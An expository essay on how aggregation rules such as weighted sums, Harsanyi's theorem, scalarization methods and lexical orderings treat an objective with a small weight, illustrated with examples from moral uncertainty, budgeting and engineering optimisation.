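# How aggregation rules treat an objective with a small weight

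## What it means for a small-weight objective to matter

Most decisions serve several objectives at once. Someone choosing a job cares about the pay and the work, and perhaps a little about the length of the commute. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the values of all the objectives into one ranking of the options, or into one choice. Economists, engineers and philosophers have proposed many such rules, which differ sharply in how they treat an objective with a small weight. Some can give it nothing no matter how many times the choice is repeated, while others give it something every time. This difference is relevant to how a donor splits a budget, how a parliament treats a small party and, more recently, whether an AI that cares only slightly about humans would spare them.

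### Components, weights and the options on the table

A *component* is any objective that a rule combines, and it may stand for a goal, a moral view or a person. A *weight* is the coefficient that the rule attaches to a component, and a *small-weight component* is one whose weight is far below the combined weight of the others. The most familiar rule multiplies each component's value by its weight and adds the results. But other rules use the weight as an exponent, a number of votes or a chance of winning a lottery, so a weight of 0.01 can have quite different effects under different rules.

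Different aggregation rules can lead to different choices even when the weights stay the same, as an example from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and her weights are her credences (degrees of belief) in four moral views. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, so she should have the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30% goes to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a view that forbids pork and allows the rest. If Kira follows the view she finds likeliest, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, since the views that permit it have a combined credence of 50%. If she also considers how much is at stake on each view, Newberry and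 Ord think she would plausibly choose the curry, the only dish that the 10% view permits.

The options matter as much as the rule. The *feasible set* contains the options that the agent can in fact choose, and some of these no sensible rule would pick. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grant-maker who divides his belief between two versions of utilitarianism (roughly, the view that one should produce as much welfare as possible). One version counts all sentient creatures and the other only humans. Four applications reach him, with these values:

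| Application | Counting all species | Counting humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

We can rule out the rat research because the leaflets are better on one view and no worse on the other. The remaining three options, together with some mixtures of them if he can split the money, form the *Pareto frontier*. A feasible option is on the frontier if no other feasible option is at least as good for every component and strictly better for at least one.

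The frontier shows the available trade-offs but doesn't determine which one is best. Moving from the leaflets to the disease programme loses 5 points on the all-species view and gains 9 on the humans-only view, and nothing in the table settles whether that is a good trade. Engineers face the same problem when they design a product against several criteria. They often solve it by *scalarization*, which means combining the objectives into one number. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) includes among the basic questions about this step how the choice of weights controls where on the frontier the solution lands. According to *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), people expect weights to express preferences, but the effect of the weights depends strongly on how the criteria are scaled, the shape of the frontier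 and the local structure of the feasible set.

Some conflicts between components come from scarcity. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a donor who is unsure whether global health or the welfare of future generations has the better claim on her money. With unlimited funds, she could give both causes more than they could use, and her uncertainty would stop mattering. But Lloyd points out that extra resources need not help when an act is required under one moral view and wrong under another.

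### Putting numbers on value

Most aggregation rules work on *utilities*, numbers that represent how good an option is for a component. Many of these rules, including any that adds or averages utilities, need numbers that record more than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates why with two pairs of options, one with the rank numbers 2 and 4, the other with 0 and 5. If the two options in each pair are equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But rank numbers record only an order, so the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second pair's average to 5 and put it ahead.

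The standard remedy, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to measure value with lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If she becomes indifferent at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can represent these preferences by setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, which puts Bangkok at 0.75, or equally well by setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which puts Bangkok at 4.

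A *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility* is therefore an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Differences can be compared, but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so a weight has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of its component. Not every component supplies such numbers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest in *Moral Uncertainty* that Kant's ethics is an exception. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which gap is larger.

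### One unit, two objectives

A small example shows how the rules differ. An agent has one unit of a resource, such as money, hours or land, and can divide it as finely as it likes between objective A, with weight 0.99, and objective B, with weight 0.01. If B gets *x* and A gets 1 − *x*, their utilities are u_B(*x*) and u_A(1 − *x*). Each utility is 0 when its objective gets nothing and 1 when it gets the whole unit, which gives the weights a definite meaning. If both objectives always gain from more of the resource, leaving any of it unspent is wasteful, so the Pareto frontier consists of every full division from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1.

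This leaves open the aggregation rule and the shape of the two utility curves. B's utility may rise in a straight line, so that every hundredth of the unit adds a hundredth of utility, or it may climb steeply at first and then flatten. The *marginal value* of a component is the gain in total utility from spending one more unit of resources on it, where the "unit" in this example has to be a small slice. If the rule adds weighted utilities, the marginal value of B is its weight times the slope of its curve. Suppose B's utility is the square root of *x*, the amount spent on B. The slope is 5 at *x* = 0.01 and about 0.56 at *x* = 0.81, so the marginal value of B falls from 0.05 to less than 0.006, although its weight is 0.01 throughout. One can therefore infer rather little from the weight alone about the effect of spending another pound or hour.

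Philosophers have discussed similar examples with less lopsided weights. The donor in Lloyd's case has 60% credence in one moral theory and 40% in the other, and Lloyd finds it plausible that she should split her donations 60 to 40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a man with a fixed philanthropic budget who cannot decide between poverty and animal welfare, and they report anecdotally that many people in such a position feel strongly inclined to split the money. It is less clear whether people would still feel this way if one cause had a weight of only 1%. Someone who is happy with a 60–40 split may object to giving £10 of every £1,000 to a cause she thinks almost certainly misguided, or she may think she should give at least that much.

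### Four ways to matter

Saying that B matters, or that it does not, can mean at least four things, and a household budget can illustrate the differences. Suppose a family has £1,000 a month left after rent and bills, and cares mostly about its own comfort and slightly about the local food bank.

Suppose the family needs a phone contract, and two companies offer the same service at the same price, but one of them lends the food bank a van. If the family signs with that company, the small aim has *broken a tie*, because it settled a choice between otherwise equally good options and the family gave up nothing. If that company charges £2 a month more and the family still signs with it, the small aim has *changed which option the family chooses*, and the family gives up some comfort. We can tell the two cases apart by asking which contracts would be best if the family didn't care about the food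 bank. If the contract it signed is among them, the small aim at most broke a tie.

The food bank gets no money from the family in either case. *Receiving some resources* is different from influencing the choice, and can happen without it. If the family spends £10 a month at the food bank's cake stall only because it likes the cakes, the food bank gets 1% of the budget, but the family's concern for the food bank has not affected the choice.

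A small-weight objective can also matter in the sense that it *reaches a high level of its own satisfaction*. If the family only wants to keep the food bank's freezer running, and the electricity costs £10 a month, a standing order for that amount fully satisfies the aim. If the family wants the food bank to cover the £5,000 of groceries that its visitors need, the same standing order pays for 0.2% of them. If the council funds the food bank in full, the aim is fully satisfied even though the family gives nothing.

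In the example of A and B, B receives resources if *x* is above zero and has high satisfaction if u_B(*x*) is close to 1. Whether *x* = 0.01 is enough for high satisfaction depends on B's curve. To tell whether B broke a tie or changed the choice, we must compare the chosen division with whatever would have been best for A alone. So a rule that always gives B a share may still leave B with low satisfaction, and B's satisfaction may be high for reasons other than the rule.

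When the options are indivisible, the idea of a share fits poorly, but the other ways an objective can matter still apply. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three options whose utilities for two moral theories are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The middle option achieves 70% of the maximum utility on each theory, although nothing has been divided. Similarly, if Kira orders the curry for dinner, she chooses the only dish permitted by the view that has 10% of her credence, and it would be odd to describe this as a tenth of the meal.

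### Goals, moral views and people

The same formalism covers Kira's moral views, the family's aims and the parties in a parliament. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain why it covers moral views. Social choice theory, in the framework that the economist Amartya Sen developed, studies how to combine individuals' utility functions into one ranking for society. If moral theories replace individuals, and how strongly a theory favours an option replaces a person's utility, the problem has the same structure. A single agent's goals can replace individuals in the same way. The calculation uses only a feasible set, a list of utility functions and, for many rules, a list of weights. It doesn't depend on whose utilities they are, so a theorem about voters may also hold for goals.

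A goal's weight reflects how much the agent cares about it, while a moral view's weight is the agent's credence in it, which is why MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think weighted voting is a closer analogy than ordinary voting. People usually count equally, so among people a small weight tends to belong to a small group.

The formalism also leaves out that people can have claims to fair treatment, while goals need not. The residents of a village that gets nothing from the county budget year after year have grounds for complaint, even if the county as a whole does best that way. But if a woman never acts on her faint wish to learn the cello, she does not treat the wish unfairly. It is less clear whether moral views have such claims. Lloyd gives each view its "fair share" of the decision-maker's resources. Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament of moral views, and count its resistance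 to the tyranny of the majority in its favour. Lloyd motivates his approach partly by saying that moral uncertainty feels like being pulled in several directions by parts of oneself that each have preferences. That seems true to the experience, but it does not show that one wrongs a part of oneself by ignoring it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard even talk of bargaining between theories as "only metaphorical". If talk of fairness between theories is also a metaphor, a rule that protects small components needs a different defence when the components are views or goals, for instance that it is prudent to hedge when one might be wrong.

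## Weighted sums and the case for them

The weighted sum, which picks the option with the highest weighted total, gives no special protection to components with small weights. The main argument for using it is a 1955 proof by the economist John Harsanyi that a group must rank its options by a weighted sum if it wants to choose consistently under risk and respect its members' unanimous judgements. Anyone who wants a rule that protects these components more has to give up one of these aims.

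### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It has three premises. Each member of the group ranks lotteries in line with *expected utility theory*, which means ranking them by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. The group as a whole does so too. And the group's ranking obeys a *Pareto condition*, which ties it to the unanimous judgements of the members. The conclusion is that the group's utility equals

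a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant that makes no difference to any comparison.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives expected utility theory from four axioms. Two of them require that an agent can compare any two lotteries and that its comparisons never run in a circle. The *independence* axiom requires that if one lottery is better than another, adding the same chance of a further prize to both doesn't change which is better. The *continuity* axiom requires that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed by something else if the outcome's probability is small enough.

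They also give a proof that needs little mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so we can set a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0 on each person's scale. An apple has utility *a* for Ann, and a strawberry has utility *s* for Bob. On the group's scale, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. We want to find *x*, the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Consider two ways of using a coin:

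| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Win together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Win separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both lotteries, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Neither has a reason to prefer either lottery, so the Pareto condition makes the lotteries equally good for the group. "Win together" is worth half of *x*. "Win separately" is worth half the group's utility for Ann's apple with Bob's coconut, plus half its utility for Ann's coconut with Bob's strawberry.

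To find these two values, let *w* be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that yields a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way, so the group must be indifferent too, and Ann's apple with Bob's coconut is worth *aw*. If *v* is the group's utility for giving Bob a banana and Ann a coconut, the same reasoning values Bob's strawberry with Ann's coconut at *sv*. Putting the pieces together gives

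x = aw + sv.

This is a weighted sum with weights *w* and *v*, which add up to 1 because two bananas score 1 for each person and 1 for the group. The proof assumes that we can combine any fruit for Ann with any fruit for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind from the start but only made it explicit in 1992. Other mathematicians have proved the original theorem without it, though the weights may then not be unique.

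Suppose a group scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off, instead of by a weighted sum. An outcome that gives Ann and Bob 0.4 each scores 0.4. A coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0 scores 0 however it lands, so the group picks the certain 0.4. But both Ann and Bob would rather toss the coin, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is a forum post about what an AI should maximise on behalf of many people. It concludes from the theorem that we should distrust the intuition that the formula needs a separate term for equality if that intuition conflicts with the axioms.

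Two limits restrict what the theorem can support. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that continuity implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than another, so the premises exclude lexical orderings. It also notes that the theorem applies only when the probabilities are objective or agreed. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a group can respect unanimity about prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, or unanimity about the outcomes afterwards. It can do both under risk, but not under uncertainty in general.

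Suppose two friends bet £100 against each other on a match, each nearly certain that her own team will win. Both favour the bet, although it can only move money from one to the other. It is not obvious that a group should respect this kind of unanimity. This is less of a problem for a single agent with several goals, because the agent can use the same probabilities for all of them.

### How small a weight can be

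The theorem does not say what the weights should be. What it implies about their sign depends on the version of the Pareto condition, as Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out:

| Condition | What it requires of the group | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group | Any sign |
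| Semistrong Pareto | If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference holds, and if every member finds one lottery at least as good and someone finds it better, the group finds it better | Positive |

Harsanyi's 1955 version used Pareto indifference, and he suggested a stronger condition in a footnote. Pareto indifference alone would let a group give one member a weight of −1 and prefer whatever made that member worse off. Semistrong Pareto rules out negative weights but still lets the group ignore someone by giving them a weight of zero. Strong Pareto also rules out zero, since the group must count it as an improvement when one member gains and nobody loses.

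The weights are unique, apart from the choice of unit, if each member cares about something that leaves all the others indifferent. Otherwise, even the sign of a weight may be arbitrary. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give an example with three people in which the third person's utility is always the sum of the other two. If the group gives everyone a weight of 1, its utility is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, which equals 2u₁ + 2u₂. But 3u₁ + 3u₂ − u₃ also equals 2u₁ + 2u₂, so the group would make the same choices if the weights were 3, 3 and −1.

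Strong Pareto sets no minimum size for a weight, so a weight of one in a billion satisfies it just as 0.01 does. It requires the group to act on a member's preference only if nobody else loses, even slightly. A component with a tiny weight may therefore do little more than break ties.

When the components are people, one can also assume, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, that swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Together with the rest of the theorem, this principle of impartiality lets us use the same utility function for everyone and add the results without separate weights. A minority then counts for little only because it has few members. I know of no equally natural principle for goals or moral views, and it would be strange for a faint wish to count as much as a lifelong ambition.

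### Fairness and lotteries

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the premise that the group itself should follow expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate his point with one donated kidney and two patients who have equal need, expected benefit and waiting time. Many people think a coin toss should decide who gets it. Suppose each patient has a weight of 0.5 and the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either patient scores 0.5, and tossing a coin also scores 0.5 on average, so the weighted sum ranks tossing a coin and simply picking someone equally.

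Changing the weights doesn't help, because a lottery's expected utility is an average over its outcomes and so can never be higher than the utility of its best outcome. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the conflict by proving that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

The philosopher John Broome and others reply that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. If a patient who loses a fair draw is better off than one whom the doctor passed over without a draw, then "no kidney after a fair draw" and "no kidney without a draw" are different outcomes with different utilities. The coin toss can then score higher, and the group can keep expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but think it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether the redescription can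 avoid contradiction. They prefer a theory on which people can value chances for their own sake, so that a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney.

The conflict is sharper when the weights are unequal. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, giving an indivisible good to the favoured component scores 0.99, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Even a lottery that gives the small component a 1% chance scores 0.9802, so maximizing the weighted sum rules it out. A small group of people who never get a chance may reasonably call this unfair, though the objection has less force when the small component is a goal rather than a group of people.

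### What the sum adds up

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas the theorem concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which represent how someone ranks lotteries. The theorem doesn't show that equal increases in one correspond to equal increases in the other. John Weymark later developed this objection.

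Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47, while one person with 10 units and another with none have a total of about 3.16. The equal outcome ranks higher under Harsanyi's sum, although the total well-being is the same. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, this is *prioritarianism*, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

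Harsanyi wrote that maximising a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he missed Sen's point but had good reason to. She calls the dispute about whether he was entitled to treat these utilities as welfare "a semantic storm in a teacup". On her account, "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory. People could say which of two lives went better, but not, in general, whether one gap between lives was twice as large as another. Harsanyi offered one way to make the word precise.

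Fleurbaey and Mongin reply formally, starting with a scale of well-being that doesn't depend on lotteries, as Sen had asked. They imagine an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the plain sum of well-being, and assume that one can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities then also represents the observer's ranking. If people's interests vary enough, the two sums can rank all riskless outcomes the same way only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of her well-being. Anybody else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore also maximise a weighted sum of well-being. A critic can still reject the assumption about lotteries, for instance on Diamond's grounds.

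Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities rather than a single one, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he did not think their proposal settled the normative question.

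The outcome of this debate matters less for a small component than one might expect, because even if the replies succeed, its weight can still be very small. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's argument yields only *weighted* utilitarianism, and Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that their weights may be unequal. The curvature in the square-root example, however, greatly affects what such a component receives.

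### Dividing one unit

We can now return to the agent who divides one unit of a resource between A, with weight 0.99, and B, with weight 0.01. If B gets *x*, the agent maximises

0.99 u_A(1 − x) + 0.01 u_B(x).

The weights act as an exchange rate. The agent gives up a unit of A's utility only if B gains at least 99 units.

Suppose first that both utilities are linear, so that u_A = 1 − *x* and u_B = *x*. The total is 0.99 − 0.98*x*, which is highest when B gets nothing. If B turns each slice of the resource into *k* times as much utility as A does, the total changes by 0.01*k* − 0.99 for each unit that goes to B. This is negative when *k* is below 99 and positive when it is above. At *k* = 98, B gets nothing, and at *k* = 100 it gets everything. Economists call such an all-or-nothing result a *corner solution*. (Multiplying B's utility by *k* has the same effect as multiplying its weight,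 so the threshold depends on the scales.)

If the agent receives a thousand such units one after another, A gets all thousand. The smaller weight doesn't have to be very small for this to happen. Lloyd's donor, with her 60–40 credences, would also give everything to one cause if her utilities were linear and on the same scale. A simple argument supports this seemingly harsh result. If the first pound does more good at A than at B, and spending it doesn't change how much good the next pound would do at either, then the next pound should go to A as well. Someone who still wants to split the money must either doubt that the utilities are linear or reject the rule.

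With logarithmic utilities, the agent maximises 0.99 ln(1 − *x*) + 0.01 ln(*x*). At the best division, moving a small slice either way makes no difference, so 0.99/(1 − *x*) = 0.01/*x*, which gives *x* = 0.01. B gets 1% of the resource, the same as its weight. Making B a thousand times as productive doesn't change the division, because ln(1000*x*) is ln(*x*) plus a constant. But this result depends on the logarithm falling without limit as *x* approaches zero, which makes leaving B with nothing infinitely bad, whatever its weight.

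Square-root utilities lie between these cases. If u_A = √(1 − *x*) and u_B = √*x*, their squares add up to 1, so the Pareto frontier is a quarter-circle. The best division gives B about 0.0001 of the resource. B's utility rises from 0 to about 0.0101, while A's falls by only about 0.00005. B gains almost 200 times as much as A loses overall, but the agent stops when giving B any more would raise B's utility by less than 99 times the fall in A's.

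The table shows B's share of the resource for several weights and utility curves, including one that is almost straight:

| Utility of both objectives | B's weight 1% | B's weight 10% | B's weight 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power 0.9 | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% | 1.7% |
| Square root (power 0.5) | 0.01% | 1.2% | 31% |
| Logarithmic | 1% | 10% | 40% |

For a power *r* between 0 and 1, the ratio of B's share to A's is the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/(1 − *r*). With square roots the exponent is 2, and with *r* = 0.9 it is 10, which is why the small shares almost vanish. B always gets something when its utility curve is infinitely steep at zero, as all these power curves are. That amount may be too small to be useful, although a component with a ceiling might need very little.

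### When a small weight decides

Real choices often come as a short menu instead of a divisible resource. Suppose a council can build a road along one of two routes. A is travel time saved, and B is the survival of a wood. The direct route gives A 1.00 and B 0, while a slight detour gives A 0.995 and B 0.9. With the same weights as before, the scores are:

- Direct route: 0.99 × 1.00 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.990
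- Detour: 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.994

The council takes the detour and saves most of the wood. B decides the outcome even though the direct route is strictly better for A. B gains 0.9 and A loses 0.005, a ratio of 180 to 1, well above the required 99. If A lost 0.01 instead, the ratio would be 90 to 1, and the council would build straight through the wood.

A weighted sum can therefore largely satisfy a component with a small weight, provided that some feasible option does so with little loss to the other components. This is easy to miss if one thinks only about dividing a budget with linear utilities, where each unit given to B reduces A's utility by the same amount.

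### Options that no weights select

We can explain these results geometrically by plotting A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, which is very steep when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. To maximise the total, we slide the line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the feasible set. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, describe the solution as the point where the line is tangent to the frontier. The steep line touches the quarter-circle very close to the end that is best for A, and it touches the straight frontier from the linear case only at that end.

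If the frontier bulges outwards, we can reach any point on it by tilting the line. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) states the standard theorem that, in a convex problem, every Pareto-optimal solution maximises or minimises some weighted sum. But if part of the frontier curves inwards, the line rests on the points at either side and never touches the stretch between them. Jakob and Blume call this a "serious drawback" because no choice of weights selects the options on that stretch.

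A variant of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's three options shows how this happens. With utilities of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the weighted sum picks the middle option as long as neither weight exceeds 0.7. If the middle option is instead (0.4, 0.4), it is still on the Pareto frontier, since each of the others is worse for one component. But its weighted total is always 0.4, and one of the other two always scores at least 0.5, so no pair of weights selects it.

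A defender of Harsanyi can accept this result. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each component an expected utility of 0.5, which is better than a certain 0.4. If the choice recurs, alternating between the extremes has the same advantage. The defence is weaker when the agent chooses only once and cares how the final outcome is distributed. It also does little for a component with a weight of 0.01, because maximizing the weighted sum selects (1, 0) every time rather than tossing a coin or alternating.

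Even where every point is reachable, weights can be a poor guide to the outcome. In the power 0.9 example, B's share of the resource is 1.7% at a weight of 0.40, about 12% at 0.45 and 50% at 0.50. Evenly spaced weights would therefore produce solutions mostly bunched at the two ends. Williams and Cai survey ways to sample weights that avoid redundant calculations, and recommend considering other methods for non-convex problems.

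One alternative is to maximise A subject to a minimum level for B. Jakob and Blume note that this method can find any Pareto-optimal solution, even on an inward-curving stretch, though finding each one may require solving several problems. They also suspect that experts find it easier to name an acceptable minimum than a weight. For a small component, the difference between a minimum and a weight is considerable, because a minimum protects the component however far A has to fall within the feasible set.

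Another approach keeps the weights but changes what they multiply. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization*, treat each objective as a quantity to minimise, raise it to a power *p* and minimise the weighted sum. A higher *p* gives large values more influence relative to small ones, so it favours compromises. In the example with (0.4, 0.4), we can minimise each objective's shortfall from 1. With equal weights and *p* = 1, the weighted sum is 0.6 for the compromise and 0.5 for the extremes. With *p* = 2, it is 0.36 for the compromise and still 0.5 for the extremes, so the compromise is chosen.

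Earlier proofs that a large enough *p* makes the missing points reachable required a smooth frontier, which even simple linear problems often lack. Neussel and Stein prove the result under weaker assumptions and show how to calculate a sufficient *p*, within a chosen tolerance, for someone who wants only solutions with limited trade-offs. A trade-off limit of *K* means that whenever a different option would improve one objective, it would worsen some other objective by at least 1/*K* as much. The ordinary weighted sum with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 guarantees a limit of 99, which is the exchange rate between A and B.

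The choice of *p* can matter as much as the weights. If A has a weight of 0.99 and B has 0.01, the option (1, 0) has a total cost of 0.01 at every *p*, because only B falls short. The compromise has a total cost of 0.6^*p*, which is just above 0.01 at *p* = 9 and about 0.006 at *p* = 10. Raising *p* from 9 to 10 therefore switches the choice to the compromise, and B goes from 0 to 0.4 with no change in its weight. Engineers can vary *p* to explore the frontier, but an agent who uses the formula to make the final choice needs a reason for *p* as well as for the weights.

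## Lexical priority and tie-breaking

In a weighted sum, a component with a weight of 0.01 decides the outcome whenever it gains enough and the favoured component loses little. For some objectives, people reject such exchanges however large the gain. Few would let a government buy its citizens' right to vote, even at a price most of them would accept. A *lexical ordering* rules out all such exchanges by comparing two options on the component with the highest priority and turning to the next component only if they tie. Dictionaries order words in the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because *a* comes before *b*, regardless of the letters that follow.

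If A has priority over B, the agent finds the options with the highest value for A and then picks the one with the highest value for B. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (Letsios and Misener, 2019) defines the procedure for any number of objectives, optimising each one only over the solutions that are already optimal for every higher-ranked objective. B has a rank instead of a weight, though we can think of its weight as infinitely small.

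### The case for strict priority

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, notes that people recognise several principles of justice, which can conflict. Utilitarians settle the conflicts with a single principle. Intuitionists, as Rawls uses the term, balance the principles by judgement and deny that any further standard explains the weights. Rawls grants that they may be right, but calls their view "half a conception" of justice. People in different social positions will balance the principles differently, and if nobody can explain the weights, they have nothing left to discuss. Ranking the principles removes the need to balance them.

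Rawls's first principle guarantees equal basic liberties, and his second governs social and economic inequalities. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* quotes his rule that the basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A society may therefore accept a less extensive liberty if this strengthens the total system of liberties that everyone shares, but not in exchange for any increase in wealth, however large.

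Engineers have a similar reason to rank safety above performance. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) study systems that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. They give the example of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, some of which take absolute precedence over others, and see no straightforward way to capture such laws in a single reward without sometimes encouraging the system to put a less important law first. A designer could instead maximise performance subject to a minimum level of safety, but would have to set that level, often without knowing what is achievable. With a lexical ordering, the designer can ask for the best-performing of the safest possible systems.

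### When the second objective gets its turn

Rawls admits that a lexical ordering "appears to offend our sense of moderation and good judgment". He thinks it can work only if the earlier principles have a limited application and make definite demands that a society can fully meet. Otherwise the later principles never take effect. He supposes that a society can satisfy the principle of equal liberty, so that principle can come first. If the principle of utility came first, every later principle would be superfluous, since a society can nearly always increase total welfare a little more.

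Dividing one unit of a resource between A and B shows why this condition matters. If A gains from every extra slice, no two divisions tie, and B gets nothing even when the last slice is almost worthless to A. But if A benefits only from the first 0.9 of the unit, all divisions that give A at least 0.9 tie, and B gets the remaining 0.1. B only breaks ties in both cases, but there can be many ties when the first objective has a ceiling.

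Breaking ties can be valuable even when B receives no resources of its own. Letsios and Misener consider a factory that assigns jobs to identical machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Several schedules may achieve this. Their lexical method picks one that also minimises the second-latest finishing time, then the third-latest, and so on, without delaying the last machine. If a single disturbance follows, such as a cancelled job or a broken machine, they prove that their repaired schedule takes at most twice as long as the best possible new one. An arbitrary optimal schedule has no such guarantee and can do badly in the worst case.

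Rawls says that a lexical ordering "cannot be strictly correct" in general, but that it may be "an illuminating approximation" under special though significant conditions.

### Why a single number cannot represent the ordering

In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function represents a lexical ordering when both components vary continuously. Suppose the first component, A, and the second, B, can each take any value from 0 to 1, and a function *u* gives a higher number to every lexically better option. Then for each value *a* of A, u(*a*, 1) must be higher than u(*a*, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of *a* cannot overlap, because the worst option with a higher *a* beats the best option with a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values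 of *a* and only countably many fractions.

*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) points out that a weighted sum with two positive weights cannot reproduce the abrupt jumps of the lexical ordering. If B has any positive weight, a large enough gain in B outweighs a small enough loss in A, but if its weight is zero, the sum no longer uses B to break ties.

A lexical agent also violates continuity, the axiom that excludes lexical orderings from Harsanyi's theorem. If avoiding a death has lexical priority over pleasure, no amount of pleasure compensates for even a one-in-a-billion chance of an extra death. Lexical priority is compatible with the other axioms, so its defenders can keep independence and avoid circular preferences. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent who drops continuity but keeps the other axioms can still rank lotteries by expected utility, though each utility may be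 a list of numbers compared lexically.

### When a weighted sum gives the same choice

Debreu's proof depends on a continuum. If the values of A come in steps, an ordinary weighted sum can reproduce the lexical ordering exactly. Let *r* be B's weight divided by A's, so that the agent maximises u_A + *r*u_B. Suppose that any two options with different values for A differ by at least *d*, and that no two options differ by more than *R* on B. An option that is better for A is then ahead by at least *d*, while its disadvantage on B counts for at most *rR*. If

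r < d/R,

the lead is larger than any possible disadvantage, so A decides. If two options tie on A, B decides, because *r* is still positive.

Imagine an ambulance service that chooses between plans for the night. A is the number of emergency calls it answers on time, so *d* is 1. B is the money saved in pounds, which varies by at most 500 between plans. Any *r* below 1/500, or 0.002, therefore gives the lexical choice:

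| Plan | Score at r = 0.001 | Score at r = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 calls, nothing saved | 20 | 20 |
| 19 calls, £500 saved | 19.5 | 20.5 |

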